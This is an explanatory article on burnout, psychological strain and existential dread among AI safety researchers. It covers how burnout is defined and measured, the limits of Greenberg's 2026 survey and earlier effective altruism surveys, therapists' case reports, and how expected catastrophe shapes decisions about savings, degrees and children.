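# Wellbeing, burnout and psychological pressure among AI safety researchers

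## What is AI safety work, and what does burnout mean?

AI safety work is research, policy work and organising to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many people in the field believe that the technology they study could kill or disempower humanity, perhaps within years. Their jobs also involve managers, deadlines and grant applications, as ordinary jobs do, and such jobs wear people out in any field. Understanding their wellbeing requires looking at both their beliefs and their working conditions.

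### Who does the work, and where

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have their own safety teams. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, these teams train models to behave well, test them for dangerous abilities and study how they compute their answers. Governments run bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the European AI Office. Among the non-profits, METR and Apollo Research evaluate models, while PauseAI campaigns to halt their development. Professors and doctoral students work on the subject at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere. Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants or savings. Many newcomers start on a fellowship, a paid placement of a few months. Much of the work is not research. Operations staff run payroll and hiring, "fieldbuilders" organise courses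 and student groups, and roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide decide which projects get philanthropic money.

Nobody knows exactly how many people do this work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy or advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. In its February 2026 article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important challenges from AI. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd is confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

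The counts differ mainly because the people making them define the field differently. The figure of 1,100 comes from adding up staff at organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out academics who do similar work under another label and most people who work on their own. It also depends on guesses about each organisation. The first version listed 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the centre counted about 18. It listed 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned advanced AI.

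Estimates for the companies vary even more. That first version counted 25 people at OpenAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson counted roughly 373 safety staff, including about 200 at OpenAI, among more than 11,000 employees at four companies. The two counts are six months apart, and hiring can hardly explain an eightfold difference. Without an agreed list of who belongs to the field, wellbeing researchers cannot draw a random sample from it.

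### What they believe is at stake

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety workers worry about several ways this could happen. People could lose control to AI systems more capable than they are, a small group could use AI to take power and keep it, or someone could use AI to design a biological weapon.

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in this area asked attendees how likely they thought human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine were 70% or higher. The question covered every cause, not only AI. Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent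 disempowerment, which they said might not be bad.

These are leaders' views, and the organisers had invited people who already thought existential risk deserved their careers. One critic guessed that the guest list represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Many AI researchers think the danger is lower. 80,000 Hours cites a survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts in which the median estimate among 2,778 AI researchers was at least a 5% chance that advanced AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, though a third to a half of them said 10% or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, gave it 0.38%. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, called such worries "preposterous". Part of the gap comes from the wording, since extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment.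 Part may come from timing, since the tournament took place before most of the recent progress in AI, and 80,000 Hours expects that both the experts and the superforecasters would now give higher figures. There is still real disagreement, and people in AI safety work knowing that well-informed colleagues think they are wrong.

They also disagree about timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed humans at most important work. The summit's organisers defined the threshold as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were 2033 for an even chance of such AI and 2030 for a one-in-four chance. Timelines affect private decisions, such as whether to begin a five-year doctorate or when to have children, as well as organisations' priorities. 80,000 Hours (2025) shifted its efforts towards AI because it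 thought companies could plausibly build human-level AI by 2030.

Many AI safety workers come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its members compare the world's problems by their size, how few people work on them and how much one more person could achieve. They often judge uncertain projects by expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, so a small chance of preventing an enormous loss can outrank a certain but modest benefit. Someone who chose AI safety this way picked it as the best use of their life, so they can see a wasted afternoon differently from a colleague who came from computer security and answered a job advertisement.

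### What counts as burnout

The World Health Organization includes burnout in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases, the ICD-11, as the result of chronic stress at work that nobody has managed to bring under control. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) gives it three dimensions:

- exhaustion, or a feeling that one's energy has run out;
- mental distance from the job, or negative and cynical feelings about it;
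- reduced effectiveness at work.

WHO classifies burnout as a reason for contacting health services rather than as a medical condition, and it applies the term only to work. Clinicians must also rule out other explanations first. Healio's *WHO adds burnout to ICD-11* (2019) lists adjustment disorder, disorders specifically linked to stress, and anxiety- or fear-related disorders; the American Medical Association's list includes mood disorders, such as depression. The restriction to work fits AI safety imperfectly, because a researcher may lie awake over a late report, which is a work problem in WHO's sense, or because she expects her children to die young, which might keep her awake in any job.

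Researchers usually measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire dating from 1981. Respondents mark how often they have each feeling, from "never" to "every day". *The Impact of Career Plateau on Job Burnout in the COVID-19 Pandemic* quotes items from the 16-item general version. "I feel used up at the end of a work day" measures exhaustion, "I doubt the significance of my work" measures cynicism, and "I can effectively solve the problems that arise in my work" measures efficacy, where a low score is a sign of burnout. The cynicism item could be misleading in AI safety, because a researcher may have thought hard about her line of research and doubt that it will reduce the risk, but still care about the work as much as ever.

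The inventory gives three separate scores and no cutoff between sick and well. In *How to Measure Burnout Accurately and Ethically*, Maslach and Leiter (2021) object to adding the scores together, because very different people can reach the same total. They also object to treating one bad score as burnout, which counts employees who are only tired. Some researchers split their sample into thirds and report that a third is highly burned out, but this method gives the same result for any sample. Maslach and Leiter instead sort people into five profiles. "Overextended" people score badly on exhaustion alone, "disengaged" people on cynicism alone and "ineffective" people on efficacy alone. People with the burnout profile score badly on all three, and engaged people score well on all three. By this method, 10% to 15% of employees fit the burnout profile and around 30% are engaged.

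The boundaries between profiles depend on how a person's scores compare with the average of a comparison group. *A message from the Maslach Burnout Inventory Authors*, posted in 2019 by the inventory's publisher, Mind Garden, sets the thresholds at 0.5 standard deviations above that average for high exhaustion, 1.25 for high cynicism and 0.1 for high efficacy (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). A person's profile can therefore change with the comparison group. If investigators compared AI safety workers only with one another, they could not discover that the whole field was unusually exhausted.

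Specialists still disagree about whether efficacy, the third dimension, is part of burnout. Some, including Evangelia Demerouti and Arnold Bakker, treat exhaustion and cynicism as the core and leave efficacy out. *Leaders’ achievement goals predict employee burnout* describes the evidence as mixed and finds no consensus. These specialists all use "burnout" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, so a survey that only asks people whether they have "experienced burnout" will count many who are overextended or merely tired.

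### One researcher, five possible problems

Suppose a researcher named Ruth has spent two years at a non-profit, testing whether language models deceive their users. She tells a friend that she can't face work. We would need to know more to tell what is wrong.

A researcher's exhaustion may be ordinary tiredness. For example, she has just submitted a paper after three late nights, sleeps through most of Saturday, and is curious about the next experiment by Tuesday.

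Chronic strain is lasting trouble with rest, motivation and boundaries in someone who still functions and has no clinical disorder. A researcher with chronic strain might work most evenings, never fully take a weekend off, read AI news in bed and feel guilty on holiday, yet still do good research and enjoy her friends. This seems to be common in the field. Spencer Greenberg, who surveyed people working on existential risk and other neglected problems, told 80,000 Hours that very few appeared to have a clinical disorder, but most found the work psychologically hard, and trouble switching off was the most frequent complaint. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, had also spoken to therapists with clients in the field, and described a "chronic, low-grade emergency state".

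Someone with burnout shows all three of the WHO's dimensions. Ruth is exhausted on Monday morning before she opens her laptop. She has begun to call safety testing "theatre" and avoids reading her colleagues' drafts. An analysis that used to take her a morning now takes three days. When she visits her sister for two weeks, she eats, sleeps and laughs, but the heaviness returns as soon as she gets a message from work.

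If she had depression, the visit would bring little relief. Depression means that her mood is low, or nothing gives her pleasure, for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. She may also stop eating properly, feel worthless or think about death. Her low mood or loss of pleasure affects how she feels about her sister and her garden as much as how she feels about language models. An anxiety disorder centres on worry that she cannot stop. The worry is present on most days for months, usually moves between subjects such as AI, her rent and a mole on her arm, and comes with muscle tension, restlessness or broken sleep. Fear about AI that follows from her considered view of the evidence is not in itself a disorder, but she can hold such a view and also have a disorder.

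These conditions overlap, and Ruth could have two at once. Some researchers argue that burnout is depression, since scores on the two correlate. Maslach and Leiter attribute this correlation to careless measurement. Depression questionnaires contain several questions about exhaustion, so anyone who reduces burnout to exhaustion will find a close match. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but we still don't know from their reply how many people with the full burnout profile are also depressed. The distinction matters for Ruth because a lighter workload may be enough for an overextended researcher, while a depressed one needs treatment whatever happens to her workload.

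### Job demands and resources

The most widely used account of how a job produces burnout is the job demands-resources model, which Demerouti, Bakker and two colleagues proposed in 2001. It starts by dividing the features of any job into demands and resources. Demands require sustained physical or mental effort and so strain body and mind. *Safety Stressors and Construction Workers' Safety Performance* gives conflicting roles, unclear roles and job insecurity as examples. Resources help a person reach the job's goals, reduce the strain of its demands or let the person grow. *A longitudinal path analysis of the reciprocal and cyclical relationships* lists constructive feedback, social support and autonomy among them.

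Two processes follow. In the first, demands gradually drain a worker's energy, and the depletion leads to burnout, worse performance and poor health, as *Job demands, resources, and task performance in Chinese social workers* sets out. In the second, resources raise motivation and produce work engagement, which Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel (2023), in *Job demands-resources theory*, define as a state of vigour, dedication and absorption. The processes also interact, because resources soften the effect of demands. A simple way to write this is

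burnout = a + b × demands − c × resources − d × (demands × resources)

where a is a baseline and b, c and d are positive numbers that researchers estimate from data. One more unit of demand then adds b − d × resources to burnout, so the same deadline costs less where resources are plentiful. Bakker, Demerouti and Euwema published evidence for this buffering, across various demands and resources, in 2005, according to Bakker and Demerouti's earlier *Job demands-resources theory* (2017), which looks back on the model's first ten years.

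In another example, Ruth is in good health and starts a new job as a safety evaluator at a frontier AI company, three weeks before it is due to release a model. She has to find out whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. On the tenth day, the engineers give her a newer version, which makes half of her results out of date. Her managers want her approval by the release date, though her job is to look for reasons to delay. Nobody has written down which results would be bad enough to stop the release. The workload, the conflict of roles and the unclear standard are all demands.

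She meets them by working nights. She sleeps less, makes mistakes and has to repeat tests, which adds to the workload. She has no say over the date and no second evaluator to check her judgement, and after the release she never hears whether anyone used her report. The next model arrives two months later, before she has recovered. After several rounds like this, she begins each new one exhausted. She starts to treat the tests as a formality, partly because that hurts less than caring about them, and she misses things she would once have caught.

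Suppose instead that the company had agreed in advance which results would delay a release and had given her the power to call for that delay. A colleague shares the night shifts, a manager tells her which of her findings led the engineers to change the model, and she takes a week off afterwards. The three weeks are just as busy, but they exhaust her less.

The remedy depends on which problems a person has. Maslach and Leiter report that overextended employees struggle mainly with workload, whereas people with the burnout profile have serious trouble in several of six areas: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. If Ruth is only overextended, a second evaluator may solve her problem. If she has concluded that the company will release the model whatever she finds, shorter hours will give her more rest but won't reduce her cynicism.

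### What is good about the work

AI safety work also has features that protect people, some of which are hard to find in other jobs. The most obvious is a sense of purpose. A therapist who works with effective altruists has noted that they rarely feel lost, a complaint the therapist often heard from other clients. The problems are also interesting, and they draw on computer science, philosophy, politics and psychology. Because the problems are too large for anyone to tackle alone, people work with others who care about the same thing, and many find friends and support among them.

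In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez told Greenberg that becoming convinced of existential risk had at first brought a kind of high. It felt like learning something true and important that few others took seriously, and the ideas were as absorbing as a good science-fiction novel. Greenberg thought this experience was common and was a little wary of it, because people in many walks of life enjoy feeling that they have special knowledge about the fate of the world. Some of the therapists Rodriguez consulted had seen the excitement come first and the constant state of alarm begin later, after people started work.

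## How common are distress and burnout in the field?

Nobody has published a burnout rate for a representative sample of AI safety workers. The closest thing is a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, that also covered people working on several other causes. The survey is good evidence that many people find this work psychologically hard, but a poor basis for estimating what share of them do.

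### Greenberg's 2026 survey

Greenberg's team recruited by open invitation. In a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, the team described the survey as being about the psychological challenges of working on "high-impact problems" and what helps people deal with them. The examples it listed were existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety. People could take part whether they were still doing this kind of work or had left it. Responses were anonymous. The survey took about five minutes, or 10 to 15 with the optional questions.

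Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives the number as about 80. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Respondents chose the problems they faced from a list, and the median respondent chose six. The first nine rows of the table are items from that list, and the last two come from separate questions. The two right-hand columns are calculations of how far the true figures could be from the reported ones.

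| What respondents reported | Share | Range from chance alone, with 80 answers | True share if people with the problem were twice as likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 58–78% | 52% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 49–71% | 43% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% | 42% |
| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% | 39% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% | 37% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% | 19% |
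| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% | 17% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% | 18–38% | 16% |
| Fear of death | 22% | 13–31% | 12% |
| Problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness | 52% | 41–63% | 35% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 34–56% | 29% |

Imposter syndrome is the private fear of not being good enough for one's job and of having been hired by mistake. Fear of death could mean fear of one's own death, or of the deaths of loved ones or others. Greenberg's team combined hopelessness with depression because the two often occur together, so the 29% includes people who think humanity's prospects are poor but aren't depressed.

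One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough" when the world's needs are practically unlimited. Another said they had swung between working frantically and being too burnt out to do anything but procrastinate.

Very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Rodriguez was surprised, given how many had thought about leaving, and asked whether the two questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a lot without fitting the pattern of either disorder. Both could be right, since a person who sleeps badly, feels guilty every weekend and wonders about changing career may still be far from meeting the criteria for a diagnosis.

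The low rate of disorder is in one way the most reassuring result, because a survey about psychological challenges probably attracts people who have them. If few people had a disorder even in that group, the rate in the field as a whole should be lower still. This reasoning doesn't cover people who were too ill to fill in a questionnaire, or who had left the field and stopped reading the forum.

### What 80 answers can show

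Suppose that Greenberg's team had drawn 80 people at random from everyone who does this kind of work. The result would still differ from the true figure by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For burnout, p is 0.59 and n is 80, so the margin is about 11 percentage points and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 70%. With 60 answers the margin would be 12 points, and with 110 it would be 9.

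The survey is precise enough to show that difficulty switching off is clearly more common than fear of death, but not to rank the most common problems reliably. With 80 respondents, each person accounts for 1.25 percentage points, so imposter syndrome is ahead of burnout by about one respondent and ahead of guilt by about three. The figures also don't establish that most people in the field are less effective because of these problems, since a result of 52% is compatible with a true figure of 41%.

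Self-selection is a bigger problem. The people who answered had seen a notice about psychological challenges and chosen to respond. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 420 have experienced burnout. If 10% of those 420 fill in the survey but only 5% of the other 580 do, the survey gets 42 responses from the first group and 29 from the second. Burnout then appears in 59% of responses, although the true rate is 42%.

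More generally, if people with a problem are r times as likely to answer as people without it,

true share = p / (p + r(1 − p))

If r is 3, a reported 59% means a true rate of 32%. Exhausted people may instead avoid answering another questionnaire, and if they were half as likely as others to respond, the true rate would be 74%. The survey seems more likely to overstate the problems than to understate them, because the notice announced the survey's subject, but no one knows the value of r. A larger survey recruited in the same way wouldn't remove the bias. With 8,000 responses, the margin of error would shrink to about one point, but the result could still be 17 points too high.

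Even if people who had considered cutting back or leaving were twice as likely as others to respond to the survey, they would still make up 29% of the field. If they were three times as likely, they would make up 21%. An employer would worry about either figure. Both include anyone who has thought about working four days a week, though, so they are not forecasts of how many people will leave.

The published figures combine respondents who worked on different causes, such as AI safety and farm animal welfare, and these calculations do the same. If half the respondents worked on AI safety, an overall burnout rate of 59% could mean 68% among them and 50% among everyone else, or the reverse. Separate figures for 40 AI safety workers would also be imprecise, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

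### What people mean when they tick a box

The burnout figure also depends on what respondents meant by the word. Greenberg said that 59% had "some experience with burnout", which might mean a loss of motivation or feeling too stressed to function. That is much looser than the full burnout profile, which fits 10% to 15% of employees in general. The two figures therefore don't show that burnout is four or five times as common in this group as in other jobs.

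The period the answers cover is also unclear. Greenberg spoke of challenges that people "face", which suggests the present, but someone who burned out in 2022 and has since recovered could reasonably report experience with burnout. The share of people who have ever burned out can be much larger than the share who are burned out now. If 10% of those who had never burned out did so each year, 57% of people would have burned out at least once after eight years, even if few were burned out on any given day.

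The list affects the results, because people recognise problems on it that they wouldn't have thought to mention. In Greenberg's survey, 22% ticked fear of death, but only about 9% mentioned it when asked an open question about their challenges. Loneliness and relationship difficulties, ticked by 32% and 28%, came up in about 13% of the open answers. The lower figures may be closer to the share of people for whom these are the main difficulty, since the higher ones include people who have the problem but would put something else first.

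The median of six problems can't be compared with a count from another questionnaire, because a longer list gives people more to tick. The nine published percentages add up to an average of only about four problems per person, which suggests that the list included other problems that many people chose.

The survey also gave respondents no way to report that the work had helped their mental health. Its scale measured only how difficult the work had been for them, from no difficulty to a lot. A couple of people complained about this. One said that hopelessness had been among their biggest problems before they started the work, and that the work had largely resolved it. Others said that their anxiety fell once they began doing something about the danger, even something small. The scale records such people as unharmed and misses their improvement. The results don't show how many there are, or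 whether their gains are large enough to offset some of the harm to others.

### The effective altruism surveys of 2018 and 2021

Two surveys of effective altruists came before Greenberg's, though neither was specifically about AI safety. The 2018 EA Mental Health Survey was meant to measure how common mental health problems were in the movement and what effects they had. According to *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, the second survey was meant to learn more about people who were already struggling, including what they needed and what care they could get.

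The organisers advertised the survey through Slack channels, Facebook groups and the movement's newsletter, in two rounds between March 2021 and January 2022, and received 352 responses. The second round's advertisement didn't make clear at first that the survey was for people who were struggling, and the organisers later removed four people who said they weren't. Nearly two thirds of the participants were aged 21 to 30, and more than 60% lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

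Of the 322 people who answered a question about what they "could use support with", 66% chose anxiety, 60% depression and 49% burnout. Social difficulties came next at 26%, followed by attention deficit hyperactivity disorder at 25%, trauma at 19%, disordered eating at 11% and obsessive compulsive disorder at 9%. The organisers didn't ask whether a doctor had diagnosed any of these.

These figures show what kinds of help people wanted among those who answered an advertisement for people who needed help, so they don't show that 60% of all effective altruists are depressed. The lower figure for depression in Greenberg's survey, 29% compared with 60% in 2021, isn't evidence that anyone's health improved, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

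Women made up 42% of participants, compared with about 27% in two general surveys of the effective altruism movement. The organisers couldn't tell whether women in the movement struggled more often or were more willing to take part.

The 2021 survey shows that many struggling people went without care. Of 346 respondents, 157 disagreed that they were getting the mental healthcare they needed, 132 agreed, and 57 said they didn't need any. In answer to another question, 65 people said they hadn't looked for care in the previous year but thought they would have benefited from it. Most of the 65 said stigma held them back somewhat or not at all. Most had also rarely or never had financial difficulties because of mental healthcare, though that may be because they hadn't tried to get any.

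The survey didn't list guilt or existential dread among its options. Participants could add them under "other", but no more than about 2% wrote in either one. Five years later, 56% of Greenberg's respondents ticked guilt. Much of the gap is probably because Greenberg's team listed guilt as an option, though the movement may also have become more guilt-ridden, and someone can feel guilty without wanting support for it.

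### Reports from inside the institutions

Surveys that recruit on forums may miss people at government institutes and companies, who have less reason to read those forums. Journalists have reached some of these people. "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society" (*Financial Times*, 22 September 2026) is about strain among people who build AI or test its safety.

The article's most specific claims concern Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models. Several employees there had taken leave or received professional counselling because of psychological difficulties, according to 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), an account of the article published in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. The claim comes from four people with knowledge of the matter, who are not named in the account. They pointed to the intense testing before each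 new model's release and to how the technology was spreading and improving faster than staff had expected.

Four sources are enough to take the claim seriously, and people have good reasons to stay anonymous when they discuss colleagues' health. But we can't tell from these accounts how common the problem is, because "several" might mean three people or fifteen. To judge whether the institute had an unusual problem, we would need the number of people on leave for stress, the size of the staff and the equivalent rate in other government bodies with similar deadlines. The counselling is even harder to interpret, because an employee who sees a counsellor may be close to collapse or may be dealing sensibly with a bad month, and more staff will use counselling if their employer makes it easy to get.

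The two causes the sources gave also call for different responses. The institute could ease the first by hiring more evaluators or getting access to models earlier, but more staff would do little for someone distressed because AI is advancing faster than expected.

The evidence about the companies is thinner. According to the Korean headline, AI developers are taking sick leave and resigning one after another, but it gives no numbers. Earlier the same month, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic told the BBC that people still working there were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Someone who has worked at a company knows things about the mood there that an outside survey would miss. But a person who leaves because of the danger has probably talked most with colleagues who share the worry. Frightened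 people are also not necessarily burned out, and some may still be working and sleeping well.

These accounts come from a different part of the field and are consistent with Greenberg's results. They can't confirm his percentages, because journalists look for people with something to report and rarely write about evaluators who are doing fine.

### What a better survey would need

A good survey would select people from a list rather than recruit them through a public notice. Investigators could build a rough list from staff pages, fellowship alumni and grant recipients, then choose names at random from each source. A margin of error of five percentage points would require about 285 responses if the field has about 1,100 people, and only about 340 if it has 3,000.

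Getting a high response rate would matter more than selecting a larger sample. Suppose that investigators pick 400 people at random, 320 answer and 59% of those report burnout. The rate among all 400 would be between 47%, if none of the other 80 had burnout, and 67%, if all of them did. If only 80 people answered and 59% of them reported burnout, the rate could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. We can't calculate such limits for Greenberg's survey because nobody knows how many people saw the notice and didn't respond.

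People may also hesitate to answer honestly, because in a team of six a manager could easily guess which 31-year-old evaluator is thinking of leaving. An outside organization would have to hold the answers and publish results only for larger groups. The companies and government institutes would still have to let their staff take part, and they might not welcome the findings.

Investigators should use an established burnout scale, such as the Maslach inventory, and ask how often symptoms occurred in a stated period, such as the past month, to separate people who are burned out now from those who recovered years ago. They should also ask about benefits, such as a sense of purpose or relief from hopelessness, on a scale that lets respondents report that the work has improved their lives.

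To find out whether AI safety is unusually hard on people, investigators would then have to ask a comparison group the same questions. They could use early-career academics, but software engineers of the same age at the same companies would be especially useful, because they have similar pay, offices and release dates but don't study how AI might go wrong. Each group would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in burnout, such as 59% against 49%. With 80 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more.

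Finally, someone would have to repeat the survey. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) has done this for technology workers in general and found that burnout rose by 11 points in one year. Even a self-selected sample can show a trend if the same sorts of people answer each time. The result also shows why studying AI safety workers alone could mislead. If their burnout rose by ten points next year, researchers might attribute it to a frightening new model even though burnout had risen just as much among other technology workers.

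Shorter intervals would also be useful. Ruth, the evaluator with three weeks to test a model, would probably report exhaustion if surveyed on the tenth day. Her answers a month after the release would be more informative, because by then she should have recovered if she was only tired.

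## How do people live with the expectation of catastrophe?

A month's rest may cure the tiredness that follows a deadline, but it does less for someone who expects AI to kill most people alive today, because she will still expect it afterwards. People in AI safety have described this distress in essays, in interviews and to therapists. Their accounts show what it is like and what has helped some of them, but not how common each experience is.

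### The forms dread takes

Fear prepares a person to act quickly. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that hypervigilance, or constant alertness to threat, is useful when danger is close but harms body and mind if it continues, and can upset digestion. People who worry about AI risk have no moment when they can stop being alert, because they may have to wait twenty years to find out whether they are safe, rather than the few seconds it takes after jumping out of the way of a car.

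Many people who expect catastrophe check the news compulsively. Greenberg explained the habit with the example of a friend who flies regularly but remains afraid of flying. The friend studies the weather before every trip and cancels if the forecast looks doubtful. Exposure usually weakens a fear, but he learns only that flying is safe for people who check the weather. Similarly, a researcher who reads every post about a new model may come to feel that she can bear the danger only while she is watching it.

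Rodriguez raised the objection that flying is safe and AI may not be. She answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, readers are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. He recommended choosing a few good sources and relying on them to report anything important. AI safety workers can't give up the news altogether, because their job requires them to follow some of it.

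Dread also comes and goes. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Hutchinson (2026) describes how her friends in effective altruism have reacted to short timelines. One compares the experience to crossing a very high glass bridge, where everything seems normal until he looks down and is overwhelmed by vertigo. Another had a couple of months of low mood after AI advanced faster than they expected. Someone else finds ordinary decisions hard because they can no longer picture what being a parent will involve. A woman who thinks doom is likely and close stays calm by telling herself "we will win".

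Some people feel very little about the catastrophe they expect. This is often harmless, because it is hard to have feelings about something nobody has experienced. Numbness is more worrying when it spreads to the rest of life and a person stops caring about friends, music or her own plans.

Anticipatory grief is mourning for a loss that is expected but has not yet happened. Families often feel it when a relative has a terminal illness. Hutchinson's account of her son comes close to it. She can't bear the idea that he might not reach adulthood, and she fears that she will "break" if she looks too hard at the future. Unlike most families facing a terminal illness, someone who grieves for humanity has no diagnosis or date to go by, may turn out to be wrong, and lives among people who mostly don't expect the loss. Some climate scientists report similar feelings, which researchers have called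 pre-traumatic stress.

### Ivanov's cases

In 2023, Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients work on AI safety, described the patterns he had noticed. He illustrated them with six cases, changing the details to keep the people anonymous.

- Alex, an engineer at a company that works against ageing, believes that AI will either destroy humanity or bring a utopia in which it cures ageing anyway. He decides that his job is meaningless and leaves it. He also wonders whether to invest, exercise or floss his teeth.
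- Bella, who was already anxious, can't tell whether humanity has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious and leaves her feeling that even her therapist doesn't understand.
- Chang, a scientist at an AI company, spends his free time on AI podcasts and forums. He lives far from others in the field, and when he explains the problem at his aunt's birthday party his family is only mildly curious.
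- Dmitry, a student, thinks about AI safety or works on it all the time. He burns out without realising what has happened, then becomes depressed because he can't work.
- Ezra, a recent graduate, finds the other applicants intimidating. Every organisation he applies to rejects him, and he takes an unrelated job that makes him sad.
- Francesca, an academic computer scientist, finds the arguments for existential risk sound. She sometimes doubts them because many leading scientists regard people who worry about it as weirdos.

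Ezra and Dmitry have problems that a therapist might see in any competitive profession. Alex and Bella are distressed by what they believe about the future. This belief needn't be pessimistic, since Alex's work on ageing would seem pointless to him even if he were certain of a utopia. Ivanov regards this kind of distress as a more severe version of the old worry that life has no ultimate meaning. He treats it by helping clients find things worth doing anyway, which doesn't require them to settle what AI will do.

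### Savings, study and children

Someone who takes these forecasts seriously has to decide how far to act on them in private life. "No point in saving for retirement" is one of the remarks that Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, reports hearing among people worried about AI. A simple model shows how pessimistic a person would have to be for this to make sense. Suppose that life consists of working years and equally long retirement years, and that each doubling of a person's spending improves her life by the same amount. If q is the probability that she will reach retirement and still need money, the best share of her earnings to save is

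share saved = q / (1 + q)

If she is sure to need the money, she should save half. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone will be dead by then, q is 0.75 and she should save 43%, only a seventh less. Alex expects money to be useless in the good future as well as the bad one, so if he puts q at 0.1, he should save 9%. Giving up on a pension therefore makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that one of the two extremes will happen. People also need savings sooner, to pay the rent between grants or after leaving a job, which the model leaves out.

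Long degrees raise a similar problem. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish in 2031. The summit leaders' median date for AI that could do most jobs was 2033, so she would probably graduate shortly before it arrived. It is harder to say what the degree would then be worth. Barak (2025) tried to reassure young readers in *You will be OK*, but several replied that he had missed what worried them. One said that students often asked for career advice and that the only honest answer was "I don't know", apart from a warning against entry-level software jobs. Another wrote that experts disagree so widely that young people have no default path to follow, and that most can't afford to prepare for every possible future. Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accepted that he had addressed only part of what people fear, and perhaps not the most important part.

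People who expect catastrophe may postpone having children because they fear the child will die young, or because they think the next few years matter too much to spend on anything but work. Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, postponed for the second reason. In her essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she argues that AI risk seldom justifies putting ordinary life on hold, and she describes her own history in a comment beneath it.

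Around 2016 Salamon very much wanted to try for a child, but she thought that advanced AI might come soon and that she could help make it safe, so she decided to wait until afterwards. She tried to work out whether she accepted the plan emotionally as well as intellectually, and consulted people who might understand the psychology. When she asked others again a few years later, the plan still seemed to be working. Yet she ended up in what she calls "a sort of bleached out depression" and had difficulty caring about anything. She thinks this was partly a result of the decision, though she found the connection very hard to see.

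One person's recollection can't establish that postponing a child causes depression, and people who were content to postpone have less reason to write about it. A man who replied to Salamon said he didn't feel he was giving anything up by not having children. Salamon's account does show that careful thought and friends' approval may not be enough to catch this kind of mistake. The harm from delay also grows while the forecasts remain uncertain, and anyone who put off having a child in 2016 because of AI has now waited ten years.

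One way to reassure parents who fear that their child will die is to compare the risk from AI with familiar dangers. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of writing on how to cope, quotes an essay by Justis that assumes a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse. Americans have about a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and a 14% chance of dying of cancer, yet they still have children. The comparison works at 2%, but Scammell and DivineMango's suggestion that it might hold for anything below about 40% seems too generous. The summit leaders' median estimate was 25%. Although their question also covered outcomes short of extinction, a risk of that size is far larger than the risk of dying in a car crash, and the catastrophe would kill people much earlier in life than most cancers do.

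A friend reminded Hutchinson that AI might raise her son's life expectancy, because he could live enormously longer if things go well. She found this surprisingly comforting. But a high life expectancy can hide the risk that a parent fears. A boy with a 25% chance of dying at ten and a 75% chance of living to 150 would have a life expectancy of 115 years. A father who replied to Hutchinson relied on the simpler thought that his son was more likely than not to reach old age, and had faced worse odds as a newborn in intensive care.

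### "Death with Dignity" and the reactions to it

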